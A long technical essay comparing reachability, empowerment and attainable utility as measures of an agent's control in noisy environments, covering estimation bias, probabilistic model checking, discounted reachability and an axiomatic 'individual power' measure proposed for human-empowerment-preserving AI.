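Capacity is 1 bit. If the traveller picks each ticket half the time, all eight destinations are equally likely, so the entropy of the outcome is 3 bits. Once the ticket is known, four destinations are still equally likely, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, and 3 − 2 = 1. Two doors that always work give the same result. Jung and colleagues explain that empowerment is at its maximum when different actions have non-overlapping sets of possible results. Randomness within each set doesn't matter, because the destination always identifies the ticket.

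Attainable utility is lower than for two doors. Rewards are independent and uniform, and the traveller buys the ticket with the higher average reward. The better of two values exceeds their mean by half the gap between them, so attainable utility is 1/2 plus half the average gap. Two single rewards differ by 1/3 on average, which gives the two doors 1/2 + 1/6 = 0.667. Two averages of four rewards differ by only 0.164 on average, because high and low rewards partly cancel within each group, so attainable utility is 1/2 + 0.082 = 0.582.

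The same calculation works for any number m of destinations per ticket. The surplus is roughly 0.163/√m.

| Destinations per ticket | Reachability (states) | Empowerment (bits) | Attainable utility | Control surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.617 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.595 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 0.582 | 0.082 |
| 16 | 32 | 1 | 0.541 | 0.041 |
| 64 | 128 | 1 | 0.520 | 0.020 |

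Going down the table, reachability rises, empowerment stays constant and attainable utility falls. The row with three destinations describes a faulty mix node, an example from Chatzikokolakis and colleagues. The node always swaps exactly two of the three messages. The six arrival orders therefore fall into two classes of three, each class leads to its own three departure orders, and the node leaks exactly 1 bit.

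Attainable utility falls only if the traveller's goals distinguish one seaside town from another. If the traveller cares only about sea or mountains, all four towns share one reward and all four villages share another. The random draw within a ticket then no longer matters, so the traveller gets the better of two independent rewards and attainable utility returns to 0.667. If rewards are normally distributed, with half of their variance common to a group and half particular to each place, the surplus levels off at about 71% of its two-door value as the groups grow.

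So the 1 bit is a good guide to the agent's power when its goals concern things it can select, but it overstates that power when they concern details that chance decides. A traveller who wants to reach one particular village will get there only a quarter of the time, even with the best ticket.

### Why empowerment uses the best mix of actions

Jung and colleagues argue against weighting all actions equally, even though that would be simpler than searching for the mix that carries the most information. Their argument also applies to random outcomes.

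Jung and colleagues consider an agent that moves from a state where all 100 actions have the same effect to one where 99 share a result and one has a different result. The agent has gained a real choice, and its empowerment rises from 0 to 1 bit, but the evenly weighted information rises only from 0 to 0.08 bits. These values would be the same if the second state offered 99 mystery tickets to the seaside and one to the mountains, because a random draw within each group changes neither measure.

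The problem gets worse over several steps. Jung and colleagues describe a world with three states and two actions, in which one state is a trap. From one of the other states, the agent can always bring about two distinct results, so its empowerment, measured in effective outcomes, stays at 2 for every horizon from one step to five. The evenly weighted figure falls from 2 to 1.14 over the same horizons. These figures fit a world where only one of the 32 five-step action sequences avoids the trap, in which case even weighting mostly measures how many sequences lead into it.

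Duplicate actions do not change reachability or attainable utility, because another route to the same result adds no reachable state and does not improve the best policy. They do not change empowerment either, because it is the maximum over all action frequencies. Jung and colleagues add that they are describing an agent's body and surroundings, not a rule for choosing actions, so no set of frequencies is a natural replacement for the maximum.

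That last reason no longer applies when a particular agent is being studied. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) defines effective empowerment as the information between a language model's actions and later states, given how often the model actually takes each action. As boxes were added to a small grid world, or disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, effective empowerment fell further below the channel capacity, and the models' average reward fell too. Effective empowerment is a sensible measure of how well an agent uses its options, but a poor measure of the state, because if an agent always uses the same door, a room with many working doors scores as low as a room with one.

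### Estimated information is too high

All the numbers so far depend on knowing the transition probabilities. In practice, an experimenter often has to estimate them by trying actions and recording what happens, and these estimates are most prone to error in states where chance decides the outcome.

A spinner has 16 places and four buttons, none of which has any effect. The experimenter presses each button 100 times. Each place should come up about six times per button, but the spinner may land on place 7 ten times with one button and twice with another. The simplest method, the plug-in estimate, treats these frequencies as the true probabilities. The buttons then seem to do different things, so the estimated information between button and place is above zero. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (Ince, Schultz and Panzeri, 2015) describes the same problem in neuroscience, where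 chance differences between recordings make a neuron look more informative than it is.

For |A| actions, |S| outcomes that can all follow any action, and n samples in total, the bias is approximately

$$\frac{(|A|-1)(|S|-1)}{2n\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) derives the formula from the bias in entropy estimates, using natural units and therefore omitting the ln 2. Sampled frequencies are more uneven than true probabilities, so an estimated entropy is too low, by about (k − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits for k outcomes and n samples. In the spinner experiment, the estimate of H(S') is too low by 0.027 bits. The estimate of H(S'|A) is too low by 0.108 bits, four times as much, because each button has only a quarter of the data. The estimated difference, H(S') − H(S'|A), is therefore too high by 0.081 bits.

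Two buttons that slipped on one press in three would really carry this much information. Repeating the experiment doesn't help, since about 19 experiments in 20 would give an estimate between 0.05 and 0.12 bits. An estimate of capacity is at least as high, because maximising over action frequencies can also increase the effect of the accidental differences.

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues ran into this with a real mix node. From 1,000 trials they estimated a capacity of 0.023 bits, which looks like a small leak. But with that much data, a node that leaked nothing could easily give any value up to 0.0355. Their remedy has two parts:

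- To estimate capacity, they subtract the bias and replace any negative result with zero. (On the 16-place spinner, the replacement would bring back about 0.007 bits of the bias.)
- To check whether the true value is zero, they repeat the whole analysis 40 times and look at how much the results vary. The variance shrinks as 1/n² if the true capacity is zero and as 1/n if it is not, so with enough data the two cases separate.

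Bâ tested the subtraction in simulations with independent variables, and the corrected estimates centred near zero. Bâ also simulated a weak dependence between drivers' ages and their insurance claims, with a true value of 0.0097 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 100 samples, the bias is about three times the true value. Bâ calls the bias negligible from 500 samples on. That seems too lenient, because Bâ's own formula gives a bias of 0.006 nats at 500 samples, more than half the true value.

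Another approach is to extrapolate to infinite data. *First-principles prediction of the information processing capacity of a simple genetic circuit* (2020) computes capacity from random subsets of the data, plots the results against one over the sample size, and extends the line to where one over the sample size is zero. It also runs a control whose capacity should be zero, which is good practice when estimating empowerment.

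These corrections need many samples per outcome. In a simulation by Ince and colleagues with 256 possible responses, the uncorrected bias became negligible at about 32 trials per response for each stimulus. The same ratio would require 2,048 presses on the 16-place spinner and would leave a bias of 0.016 bits. If the outcome is instead a camera image and no image occurs twice, each image seems to identify the button that produced it. The estimate for four equally used buttons is then 2 bits, the highest possible value, even if the buttons have no effect on the image.

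*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports this kind of saturation in neural networks and finds that four standard corrections do not fix it. It recommends reporting the number of distinct outcomes divided by the number of samples, since a ratio close to 1 indicates saturation. It also merges outcomes that are functionally almost the same. If the travel agency sometimes mixed up its two mystery tickets, so that either could lead to any of the eight destinations, merging the destinations into "sea" and "mountains" would cut the bias to about a seventh and lose none of the true capacity. In general, though, merging can discard real information, so the result is safest to read as a lower bound.

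Song and colleagues instead train neural networks to match later states with actions. They tested this on text descriptions of a grid world, where many different sentences can describe the same position. Counting sentences directly gave a typical error of 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 bits for the trained estimator. The random wording multiplies the apparent outcomes without changing the agent's control, which makes direct counts less accurate.

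### Estimated reachability is too low

Sampling has the opposite effect on reachability, making it look too low, because an experimenter who counts the places seen so far can miss some but can't see an impossible one. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that if all K outcomes are equally likely, the chance that a given one stays unseen after n draws is (1 − 1/K)^n, or about e^(−n/K). For the 16-place spinner and 400 presses, this is practically zero, so the count is right even though the information estimate is wrong. For a 400-place spinner and 400 presses, it is 37%, so the experimenter misses about 147 places.

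The probability of reaching a rare place is even harder to estimate. A place with probability 1/1,000 has a 67% chance of never appearing in 400 presses. Lee and Böhme point out that its estimated probability is wrong whether or not it appears. The estimate is zero if the place never appears and too high if it does, by a factor of three on average in this case.

One remedy is the Good–Turing estimator, which estimates the total probability of all unseen places by dividing the number of places that appeared exactly once by the number of samples, n. On the 400-place spinner, about 147 places appear once, so the estimate is 147/400, or 37%, which is correct. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) gives a less biased version.

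Lee and Böhme also use the structure of the program. If a state lies beyond one that the samples did reach, they multiply the probability of getting that far by a guessed probability for each remaining step. They tested this with a tenth of the expected number of samples needed to see the target state once. Their estimates were within a factor of ten, whereas Good–Turing was off by a factor of more than 200. A Markov decision process has the same kind of structure if the modeller knows which states lead to which.

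But reachability depends on the number of unseen places, not their total probability. Ecologists have methods for estimating how many species a survey missed, and Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, set out a plan to test twelve of them on computer programs, some built so that the right answer is known. They treat the reliability of these methods as an open question. Any such method is limited because no finite sample can rule out a thousand further places that are each nearly impossible to reach. Those places would hardly affect empowerment or attainable utility, but every one would count toward plain reachability.

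### The best-looking action is partly lucky

Estimates of attainable utility are too high for a different reason, which is that they use the highest of several noisy averages. Suppose the experimenter has a goal and records the average reward over 100 presses of each of the four buttons on the 16-place spinner. The buttons are all worth the same, but their averages differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.028. The highest of the four exceeds the true value by 0.029 on average, so the estimated attainable utility across goals is 0.529 instead of 0.500. This error is about 17% of the real surplus from two working doors.

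Researchers know this problem from Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience. Its updates use the highest estimated value in the next state, which turns errors in the estimates into systematic overestimation (*Deep Double Q-learning*, 2025). *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound on this overestimation in a simple setting with normally distributed rewards, for any way of choosing actions that explores enough. In experiments, *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) found that the bias grows with the noise and shrinks when the actions clearly differ in value. Because the spinner's actions don't differ at all, it is about the worst possible case.

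Double Q-learning uses one set of estimates to pick the action and another to value it. On the spinner, the experimenter could pick a button using half of the presses and average its rewards over the other half. The luck that got the button chosen doesn't affect the second half, so the estimate is right on average. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) surveys other remedies, such as averaging several estimates to reduce the noise, or taking the lowest of several estimates for each action before picking the best action.

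When the actions really do differ, splitting the data tends to underestimate attainable utility, because the first half sometimes favors an inferior button and the second half is then used to estimate that button's value. For a fixed goal, the true attainable utility is at least the expected split-sample estimate and at most the expected single-sample estimate, so computing both gives an experimenter a rough idea of how much of the apparent control is luck.

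## Possible, probable and certain: what counts as reachable

Plain reachability has behaved differently from the other two measures so far, largely because it counts a state as reachable if the agent has any chance of getting there. Other definitions of reachability require more than a nonzero chance, or replace the yes-or-no answer with a number, and noise affects them quite differently.

### Four definitions

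Pick a target state. Each policy gives the agent some probability of ever arriving there, and at least four definitions of reachability start from these probabilities:

- The target is *possible* if some policy arrives with probability above 0. Plain reachability counts the possible states.
- The target is *certain* if some policy arrives with probability 1.
- The *success probability* is the highest probability of arriving under any policy.
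- *Discounted reachability* also depends on time. Arriving after t steps is worth γ^t, where γ is the discount rate, and never arriving is worth 0. The score is the highest expected worth under any policy.

Computer scientists have names for the yes-or-no versions of reachability. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses "positive" for possible and "almost-sure" for certain. It also defines "unsure" reachability, a probability below 1, which is useful for describing hazards. If no policy keeps the probability of reaching a trap below 1, the agent is bound to fall into it.

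The table applies three of the definitions to situations from the earlier sections, where the agent acts once and then stays where it ends up. (With a single step, discounting only multiplies every success probability by γ.)

| Situation | Possible states | Certain states | Sum of success probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 working doors | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Corridor with one exit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spinner with 16 places | 16 | 0 | 1 |
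| Two buttons, slip probability 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| One perfect button, one that works half the time | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Two mystery tickets, four destinations each | 8 | 0 | 2 |

Counting only the states that can be reached with certainty corrects the spinner's inflated score of 16, but it is too strict to measure control well. It gives 0 to both the spinner and a pair of buttons that work 90% of the time.

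The sum of success probabilities comes closest to the other measures. Like empowerment, it gives the spinner and the corridor the same score. With two buttons and two places, it even determines attainable utility. This doesn't hold in general, since the mystery tickets have the same sum as two working doors but a lower attainable utility.

### How model checkers separate them

Engineers who verify safety-critical systems need to keep these definitions apart, and they can use software called a probabilistic model checker to do it. The checker takes a description of a system with random parts, such as a machine with noisy sensors, and works out how likely the system is to do something. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains that the classical question is whether this probability meets a given threshold. Modern checkers can also compute the probability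 itself, by solving equations that link the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it.

Their running example is Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the trees. In each round a die shows one of three things:

- a type of fruit, and the player picks one piece of it, or nothing if that tree is bare
- the raven, which moves one step closer
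- a basket, and the player picks any fruit they like

The smallest version in the tutorial has two apples, two cherries and a raven two steps away. Winning is possible but not certain, because the die could show the raven twice in a row. Working backward from the end of the game gives a probability of winning of 0.571.

A player who makes the worst choice at every basket still wins with probability 0.556. The player's decisions add about 1.5 percentage points to that, and the rest depends on the die. A success probability can therefore include a lot of luck as well as power, just as attainable utility can.

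PRISM, another widely used model checker, can report both ends of this range. Its manual page *Property Specification* describes one query for the maximum probability over all policies and another for the minimum. A yes-or-no query can understate an agent's abilities. If a user asks whether the probability of reaching the kitchen is at least 1, the checker returns true only if this holds under every policy. In a room with two working doors, it returns false because the agent could choose the garden. To find out whether the agent can guarantee reaching the kitchen, the user has to request the maximum probability and check whether it equals 1.

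PRISM can also check whether a single policy meets conditions on several targets at once. In the room with two doors, the agent can reach either the kitchen or the garden with probability 1, but no single policy reaches each of them with probability 0.6. None of the four definitions captures this conflict, because each is applied to one target at a time and the agent can choose a new policy for each target.

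### Why anyone uses the yes-or-no versions

The success probability tells us whether a target is possible and whether it is certain, but we can answer these yes-or-no questions with less information. *Qualitative Logics and Equivalences for Probabilistic Systems* (2009) points out that yes-or-no answers are more robust to changes in the transition probabilities. *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives* (2011) adds that the algorithms can therefore be purely combinatorial, using only which transitions can happen and not their probabilities.

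Both yes-or-no answers stay the same if a modeller misjudges how likely a possible transition is, but they can change if the modeller is wrong about whether a transition can happen at all. If the modeller thinks that a button slips 10% of the time and the true figure is 20%, neither answer changes. If the modeller thinks that the button never slips and the true figure is one in a million, the true number of certain states is 0 instead of 2, even though each success probability is off by only a millionth.

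If a model has infinitely many states, even knowing which transitions are possible isn't enough to tell whether a state is certain to be reached. Someone who starts one step from home on an endless road and moves at random, one step at a time, will get home with probability 1 if steps toward home and away from it are equally likely. If each step has a 51% chance of leading away, the same transitions are possible, but the probability of getting home falls to 49/51, or about 0.961.

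*Symbolic Controller Synthesis for Büchi Specifications on Stochastic Systems* (Majumdar, Mallik and Soudjani, 2020) studies a harder task, in which the agent must keep returning to a target region forever. A standard method for finite models first finds the states from which success is certain, then maximises the probability of reaching one of them. With a continuum of states, this method gives only a lower bound on the maximum probability of success. Majumdar and colleagues construct an example in which success has a nonzero probability but isn't certain from any state.

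Success with probability 1 is a much weaker guarantee than success under every possible sequence of disturbances. Tests of controllers for an oscillator and a steered vehicle show the difference. When an opponent chose the disturbances, it could defeat the controller from every starting point, because it could keep repeating a harmful disturbance. When the disturbances were random, the controller succeeded with probability 1, because a run of harmful disturbances almost surely ends eventually.

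### The definition in relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues give an exact definition in their paper on relative reachability, and it is not the plain one. The reachability of state y from state x is

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y. This is discounted reachability. It satisfies a recursion over single steps. R(y;y) is 1, and for any other state

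$$R(x;y)=\gamma\,\max_a\sum_z p(z\mid x,a)\,R(z;y)$$

The paper also allows γ = 1, where the formula reduces to the highest probability that N is finite. With random transitions, this gives the success probability, although the paper's description of this case, "whether y is reachable in any number of steps", sounds like a yes-or-no question. The definition handles noise correctly at every discount rate and never counts a barely possible state as fully reachable.

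In the experiments, however, the agent builds up R from the transitions it has seen, using shortest-path updates, and Krakovna and colleagues note that this assumes a deterministic environment. If the same code ran in a noisy world, the agent would record a target as one reliable step away after a single lucky success. At γ = 1, every state that the agent had seen a path to would get the full score of 1. The program would then be computing plain reachability, based only on the transitions the agent had observed.

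### Failing and trying again

The definitions differ most when the agent can try more than once. Suppose a door is stuck. Each attempt to open it takes one step and works with probability p. If an attempt fails, the agent stays in front of the door.

The probability of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks to 0 as k grows. Eventual success therefore has probability 1 for any p above 0, so reaching the far side of the door is both possible and certain.

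Discounted reachability follows from the recursion. After one attempt, the agent is either through the door, where R is 1, or back where it started:

$$R=\gamma\,[\,p+(1-p)R\,]\quad\Rightarrow\quad R=\frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

For p = 0.1, this is 0.908 at γ = 0.99 and 0.474 at γ = 0.9.

If a rotten footbridge replaces the door, each attempt still works with probability p, but a failure is fatal. The agent can't try again after failing, so its probability of reaching the far side is p. Reaching it is still possible but no longer certain, and its discounted reachability is γp.

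| Chance that an attempt works | Stuck door: average attempts | Stuck door: eventual success | Stuck door: discounted, γ = 0.99 | Stuck door: discounted, γ = 0.9 | Footbridge: eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.900 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.818 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.908 | 0.474 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.497 | 0.083 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

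Noise causes delay at the door and loss at the bridge. Plain reachability reflects neither, while discounted reachability reflects both. The success probability reflects only the loss, so it is the same for a door that opens once in a thousand attempts as for one that always opens.

Other queries can also separate delay from loss. One is the probability of success by a deadline, which at the stuck door is 1 − (1 − p)^k for k attempts. With p = 0.1, the agent needs 44 attempts to have a 99% chance. Another is the expected time to reach the target, which at the stuck door is 1/p steps. At the footbridge, PRISM would return infinity, because it defines the expected time as infinite whenever the probability of reaching the target is below 1.

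A model checker can distinguish the door from the bridge without knowing p. To find the states from which a target is certain, it starts with all states as candidates. It rules out any action that could lead outside the candidates, discards the states that can no longer reach the target, and repeats until nothing changes. An agent that has fallen off the bridge can't reach the far side, so the first pass discards its state. Crossing the bridge could lead to that state, so the next pass rules out crossing and discards the near side too. At the stuck door, the checker discards nothing.

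Most real failures are somewhere in between. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, is fatal with probability d and otherwise changes nothing, the success probability is

$$\frac{p}{p+d}$$

A lock that opens on 10% of attempts and breaks for good on 1% eventually opens with probability 0.909. This is almost the same as the 0.908 for the stuck door at γ = 0.99, because discounting is equivalent to a risk of (1 − γ)/γ per attempt, about 1% here, that the agent runs out of time. The choice of γ therefore sets how much a delay counts as a loss.

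This choice can change which route looks better. Without discounting, the stuck door with p = 0.1 scores 1 and a footbridge that holds 80% of the time scores 0.8. The door still scores higher at γ = 0.99, by 0.908 to 0.792, but at γ = 0.9 the bridge does, by 0.720 to 0.474. The two scores are equal at γ ≈ 0.972.

The stalling and scrambling panels have the same attainable utility with one press, but allowing retries also separates them. If the agent may press again after a stall, it is certain to reach whichever place it chooses on the stalling panel. On the scrambling panel, the agent stays wherever the first press puts it, so its probability of reaching the place it chooses remains 0.9.

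A designer can sometimes make a permanent mistake less likely by accepting some delay. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, consider a person who wants a machine to do either A or B, and who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If the machine obeys at once, the person gets what they wanted with probability 0.9, and a mistake is final. If it asks for confirmation and starts again whenever the two answers differ, it does the wrong thing only when the person errs twice in the same round. The probability of success rises to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988.

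Each answer takes time, so asking more questions eventually lowers the discounted probability. With γ = 0.99 per answer, it is 0.891 for obeying at once, 0.964 with one confirmation and 0.958 with two. With γ = 0.9, it is best not to ask.

### Individual power

The sums in the first table treat two targets at 50% as equal to one at 100%. But the one certain target could arguably give a person more power than the two uncertain ones, or less. Heitzig and Potham set how the two compare with a parameter in individual power, the measure used earlier to rank the faulty button panels.

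They start from a set of possible goals. Each goal is a set of states that the person might want the world to be in. The capability C_g is the discounted probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it. It is discounted reachability with one change. Heitzig and Potham use a model of how the person would really behave, mistakes included, instead of the best policy. Individual power then combines the capabilities:

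$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent ζ works like a dial between the definitions of reachability. As ζ falls toward 0, every nonzero capability counts as 1, and the sum becomes the number of possible goals. At ζ = 1 it adds up probabilities. As ζ grows, any capability below 1 shrinks toward 0, until only certain goals count. (This last limit requires γ = 1, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow. If γ is below 1, even a certain goal loses value while the person waits for it, and in the limit only goals already attained would count.)

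Suppose one person can reach either of two goals with 95% probability, and another can reach any one of four goals with 50% probability. The first could have two buttons, each of which misses its goal 5% of the time. The second could have two tickets, each of which leads at random to one of its own two equally likely destinations.

| Exponent ζ | Sum for two goals at 95% | Sum for four goals at 50% |
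|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.949 | 2.828 |
| 1 | 1.900 | 2.000 |
| 1.08 | 1.892 | 1.892 |
| 2 | 1.805 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 1.197 | 0.004 |

At ζ = 1, the person with four goals has 1 bit and the person with two reliable goals has 0.93. At ζ = 2, the first has 0 bits and the second has 0.85. The order reverses at ζ ≈ 1.08, so setting ζ slightly above 1 can change which person ranks higher.

### The axioms behind the formula

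Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from seven axioms about how power should depend on the capabilities. The argument runs as follows:

1. Power should not depend on the names of the goals, and it should increase continuously with each capability. If two states offer the same capability for some goal, that goal should not affect which of them ranks higher. By a classical theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, power must then be an increasing function of a sum, Σ f(C_g).
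2. Adding a goal that the person can't attain should change nothing, so f(0) = 0.
3. The reliability axiom says that power rises if capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Capabilities of 70% and 30% should beat 60% and 40%. This makes f strictly convex, meaning that its graph gets steeper.
4. Multiplying all capabilities by the same factor, as an equal delay to every goal would do, should not change how states rank. Only powers and logarithms have this property. Logarithms and negative powers break down at zero, and zero is a legitimate capability, so f(C) is proportional to C^ζ with ζ above 0. Since f is strictly convex, ζ must be greater than 1.
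5. If a person plays two unrelated games at once, and each combined goal is a pair with one goal from each game, the powers should add. The sums multiply in this case, so the function outside the sum has to be a logarithm.

The axioms allow any ζ above 1. Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2, partly because it makes the scores symmetric. If the possible outcomes are divided into k goals, a person who can bring about any one of them for certain scores log2 k bits. If the same outcome happens whatever the person does, the score is 0, and Heitzig and Potham suggest that neither the person nor "nature" has any power here. If all k goals are equally likely to be met whatever the person does, nature has all the power, and it seems fitting for the score to be as far below 0 as full control is above it. The formula gives (1 − ζ) log2 k, which equals −log2 k only if ζ = 2.

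### Should reliability count extra?

The case for setting ζ above 1 rests entirely on the reliability axiom. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) motivates the axiom by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. The sum is 2 for the certain outcomes at any exponent. For the coin tosses it is 4 × (1/2)^ζ, which is also 2 at ζ = 1 and less than 2 above that. Heitzig and Potham want the certain outcomes to score higher because the measure is meant as an objective for an AI system that serves people, and such a system should have an incentive to reduce uncertainty.

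Human error provides another argument for a high exponent. Heitzig and Potham imagine a machine that can offer a person any number k of options, each meeting a different goal. Suppose the person is nine times as likely to pick the option they want as any other given option, so each capability is 9/(k + 8). At ζ = 1, which does not penalize unreliability, the sum keeps rising with k, so the machine should offer as many options as it can, even though the person would nearly always pick wrongly. At ζ = 2, the sum peaks at 8 options.

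The objection to the axiom is that it counts predictability as power. This is clearest with the spinner and the corridor, where the person has no choice in either. With 16 places and ζ = 2, the spinner scores −4 bits and the corridor scores 0, so jamming the spinner would count as a gain of 4 bits even though it gives the person no new options. This change has no value only when ζ = 1. When ζ is below 1, the measure favours the spinner, as plain reachability does.

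The axiom can even make a real choice look worse than none. Take two buttons that slip 30% of the time. At ζ = 2 the sum is 2 × 0.7² = 0.98, just below the corridor's 1. Empowerment and attainable utility both prefer the buttons, at 0.119 bits against 0 and 0.567 against 0.500. A smaller exponent reduces the problem without removing it. At ζ = 1.1, the buttons lose to the corridor once they slip more than about 47% of the time. (These sums leave out the person's current state. Heitzig and Potham's full definition requires the goals to cover every state, so some goal is always attained already. If there is one such goal, it adds 1 to both sums and doesn't affect the order.)

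The axiom also favours goals that are already easy. With ζ = 2, capabilities of 90% and 10% give a sum of 0.82, while two capabilities of 50% give 0.5. The first pair scores higher even though someone with the second goal would have a 10% chance of achieving it instead of 50%. Economists usually take the opposite view of income, counting a transfer from rich to poor as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham call their axiom the "dual" of that principle, and they use the ordinary, equalising version when they combine the power of different people.

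These objections suggest that the reliability axiom works better as a rule for a cautious assistant than as part of the definition of power. An assistant that makes a person's surroundings more predictable often helps them, even when it adds no options. But someone who wants to measure how much an agent can do has good reason to use ζ = 1. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use that value in their simulations, and their theorem linking individual power to empowerment covers it. Krakovna and colleagues in effect made the same choice, since their penalty averages changes in R without applying an exponent to them.

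ζ = 1 has a further advantage when it is unclear how finely to divide the goals. Consider again the two mystery tickets, with four seaside towns and four mountain villages. If the goals are "sea" and "mountains", both are certain, and individual power is 1 bit at any exponent. If the eight destinations are separate goals, each has a capability of 1/4. The sum is still 2 at ζ = 1, but at ζ = 2 it is 0.5, and individual power drops from 1 bit to −1.

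Heitzig and Potham recognise that the list of goals can distort the result, for instance if it contains many variations of one goal and few of another. In an appendix they consider making every state a goal, to avoid choosing a list. Their 2025 paper had advised against a similar idea, using single final states as goals, partly because such a set would cause problems when someone refines the model. This problem arises with the tickets, where a more detailed map of the coast would lower the traveller's power at ζ = 2 even though the tickets would be the same.

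## Why noise can reverse the ranking of two states

Reachability, empowerment and attainable utility have different formulas, but we can calculate all three from the agent's attainable set, which contains the probability distributions over outcomes that it can produce. Each formula measures the size of that set differently. Without noise, the sets differ only in how many outcomes the agent can reach. With noise, they can also differ in shape, so which of two sets is larger can depend on the measure.

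### The attainable set as a shape

If the only two outcomes are the kitchen and the garden, the probability of the kitchen is enough to describe a distribution. The attainable set is then an interval between 0 and 1.

| Situation | Kitchen probabilities the agent can produce | Length | Empowerment (bits) | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two perfect buttons | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
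| Both buttons slip 10% of the time | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.531 | 0.633 |
| Both buttons slip 25% of the time | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.189 | 0.583 |
| Perfect kitchen button, garden button works half the time | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.322 | 0.583 |
| Spinner with two places | only 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Corridor to the kitchen | only 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

Attainable utility depends only on the length of the stretch. One bad button and two mediocre ones tied earlier because both stretches have length 0.5. Empowerment also depends on the stretch's position, and is higher when the stretch touches an end of the line.

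With three outcomes, say kitchen, garden and cellar, the distributions fill a triangle. At each corner, the agent is certain to end up in one place, and the probability of that place rises as a point moves towards its corner. Three perfect doors give the agent the whole triangle, while two give it one side. Three doors that each work 85% of the time, with errors split evenly between the other two places, give it a smaller triangle with the same centre, which touches none of the sides. A fair three-place spinner gives it only the point at the centre.

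The same picture applies to more outcomes, though in more dimensions, and to agents that act for many steps. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) describes each policy by the share of its time that it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less because of the discount rate. These shares add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. Any mixture of two attainable distributions is also attainable, so the set of attainable distributions has no dents or holes. Its sides are flat, and its corners all correspond to policies that never choose at random.

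### Three ways to measure it

Reachability counts the outcomes that have positive probability under at least one distribution in the set. In the triangle, an outcome is excluded only if the whole set lies on the side opposite its corner. A single interior point therefore scores 3, the same as the entire triangle, so reachability depends very little on the size of the set.

Attainable utility measures how far the set extends in different directions. A reward function assigns a number to each corner of the triangle, and the expected reward of a distribution p is the weighted average Σ p(s)R(s). Points with equal expected reward lie on parallel lines across the triangle. The agent chooses a point on the edge of the set where expected reward is highest. Averaging this highest expected reward over reward functions gives attainable utility.

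The control surplus has an even simpler meaning when rewards are independent and uniform. Replacing every reward R by 1 − R leaves the distribution of goals unchanged but turns the agent's best policy into its worst. Averaging the two versions gives

$$\text{control surplus}=\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\max_{p}\sum_s p(s)R(s)-\min_{p}\sum_s p(s)R(s)\Big]$$

where p ranges over the attainable set. The surplus is half the average gap between the best and the worst that the agent could do, or half the set's average width. For two perfect doors, the gap is the difference between two random rewards, which averages 1/3, and half of that is the familiar 0.167.

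Empowerment needs a different notion of distance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log_2\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities q to outcomes whose true probabilities are p. The forecaster's surprise at an outcome is log2 of one over its forecast probability. The divergence D(p‖q) is how much more surprised the forecaster is, on average, than someone who knew p. It is zero only if the forecast is exactly right, and infinite if the forecaster rules out something that can happen. D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) usually differ, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

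Now suppose that the forecaster knows the attainable set but not which member the agent will choose, and has to make a single forecast. The best choice is the one that makes the worst case as mild as possible. This forecast is the centre of the set, and the worst-case divergence from it is the set's radius. Empowerment equals the radius:

$$\mathfrak{E}=\min_q\max_{p}D(p\,\|\,q)$$

*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credits the result to Gallager and Ryabko and its description as a radius to Csiszár. Eysenbach and colleagues compare it to placing a facility so that the farthest customer is as near as possible. Ji and colleagues extend the result to empowerment over whole policies, including in worlds with infinitely many states.

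The proof is short. Let p_a be the distribution that button a produces, and let m be the overall distribution of outcomes when the agent uses its buttons with some set of frequencies. For any forecast q,

$$\sum_a p(a)\,D(p_a\,\|\,q)=I(A;S')+D(m\,\|\,q)$$

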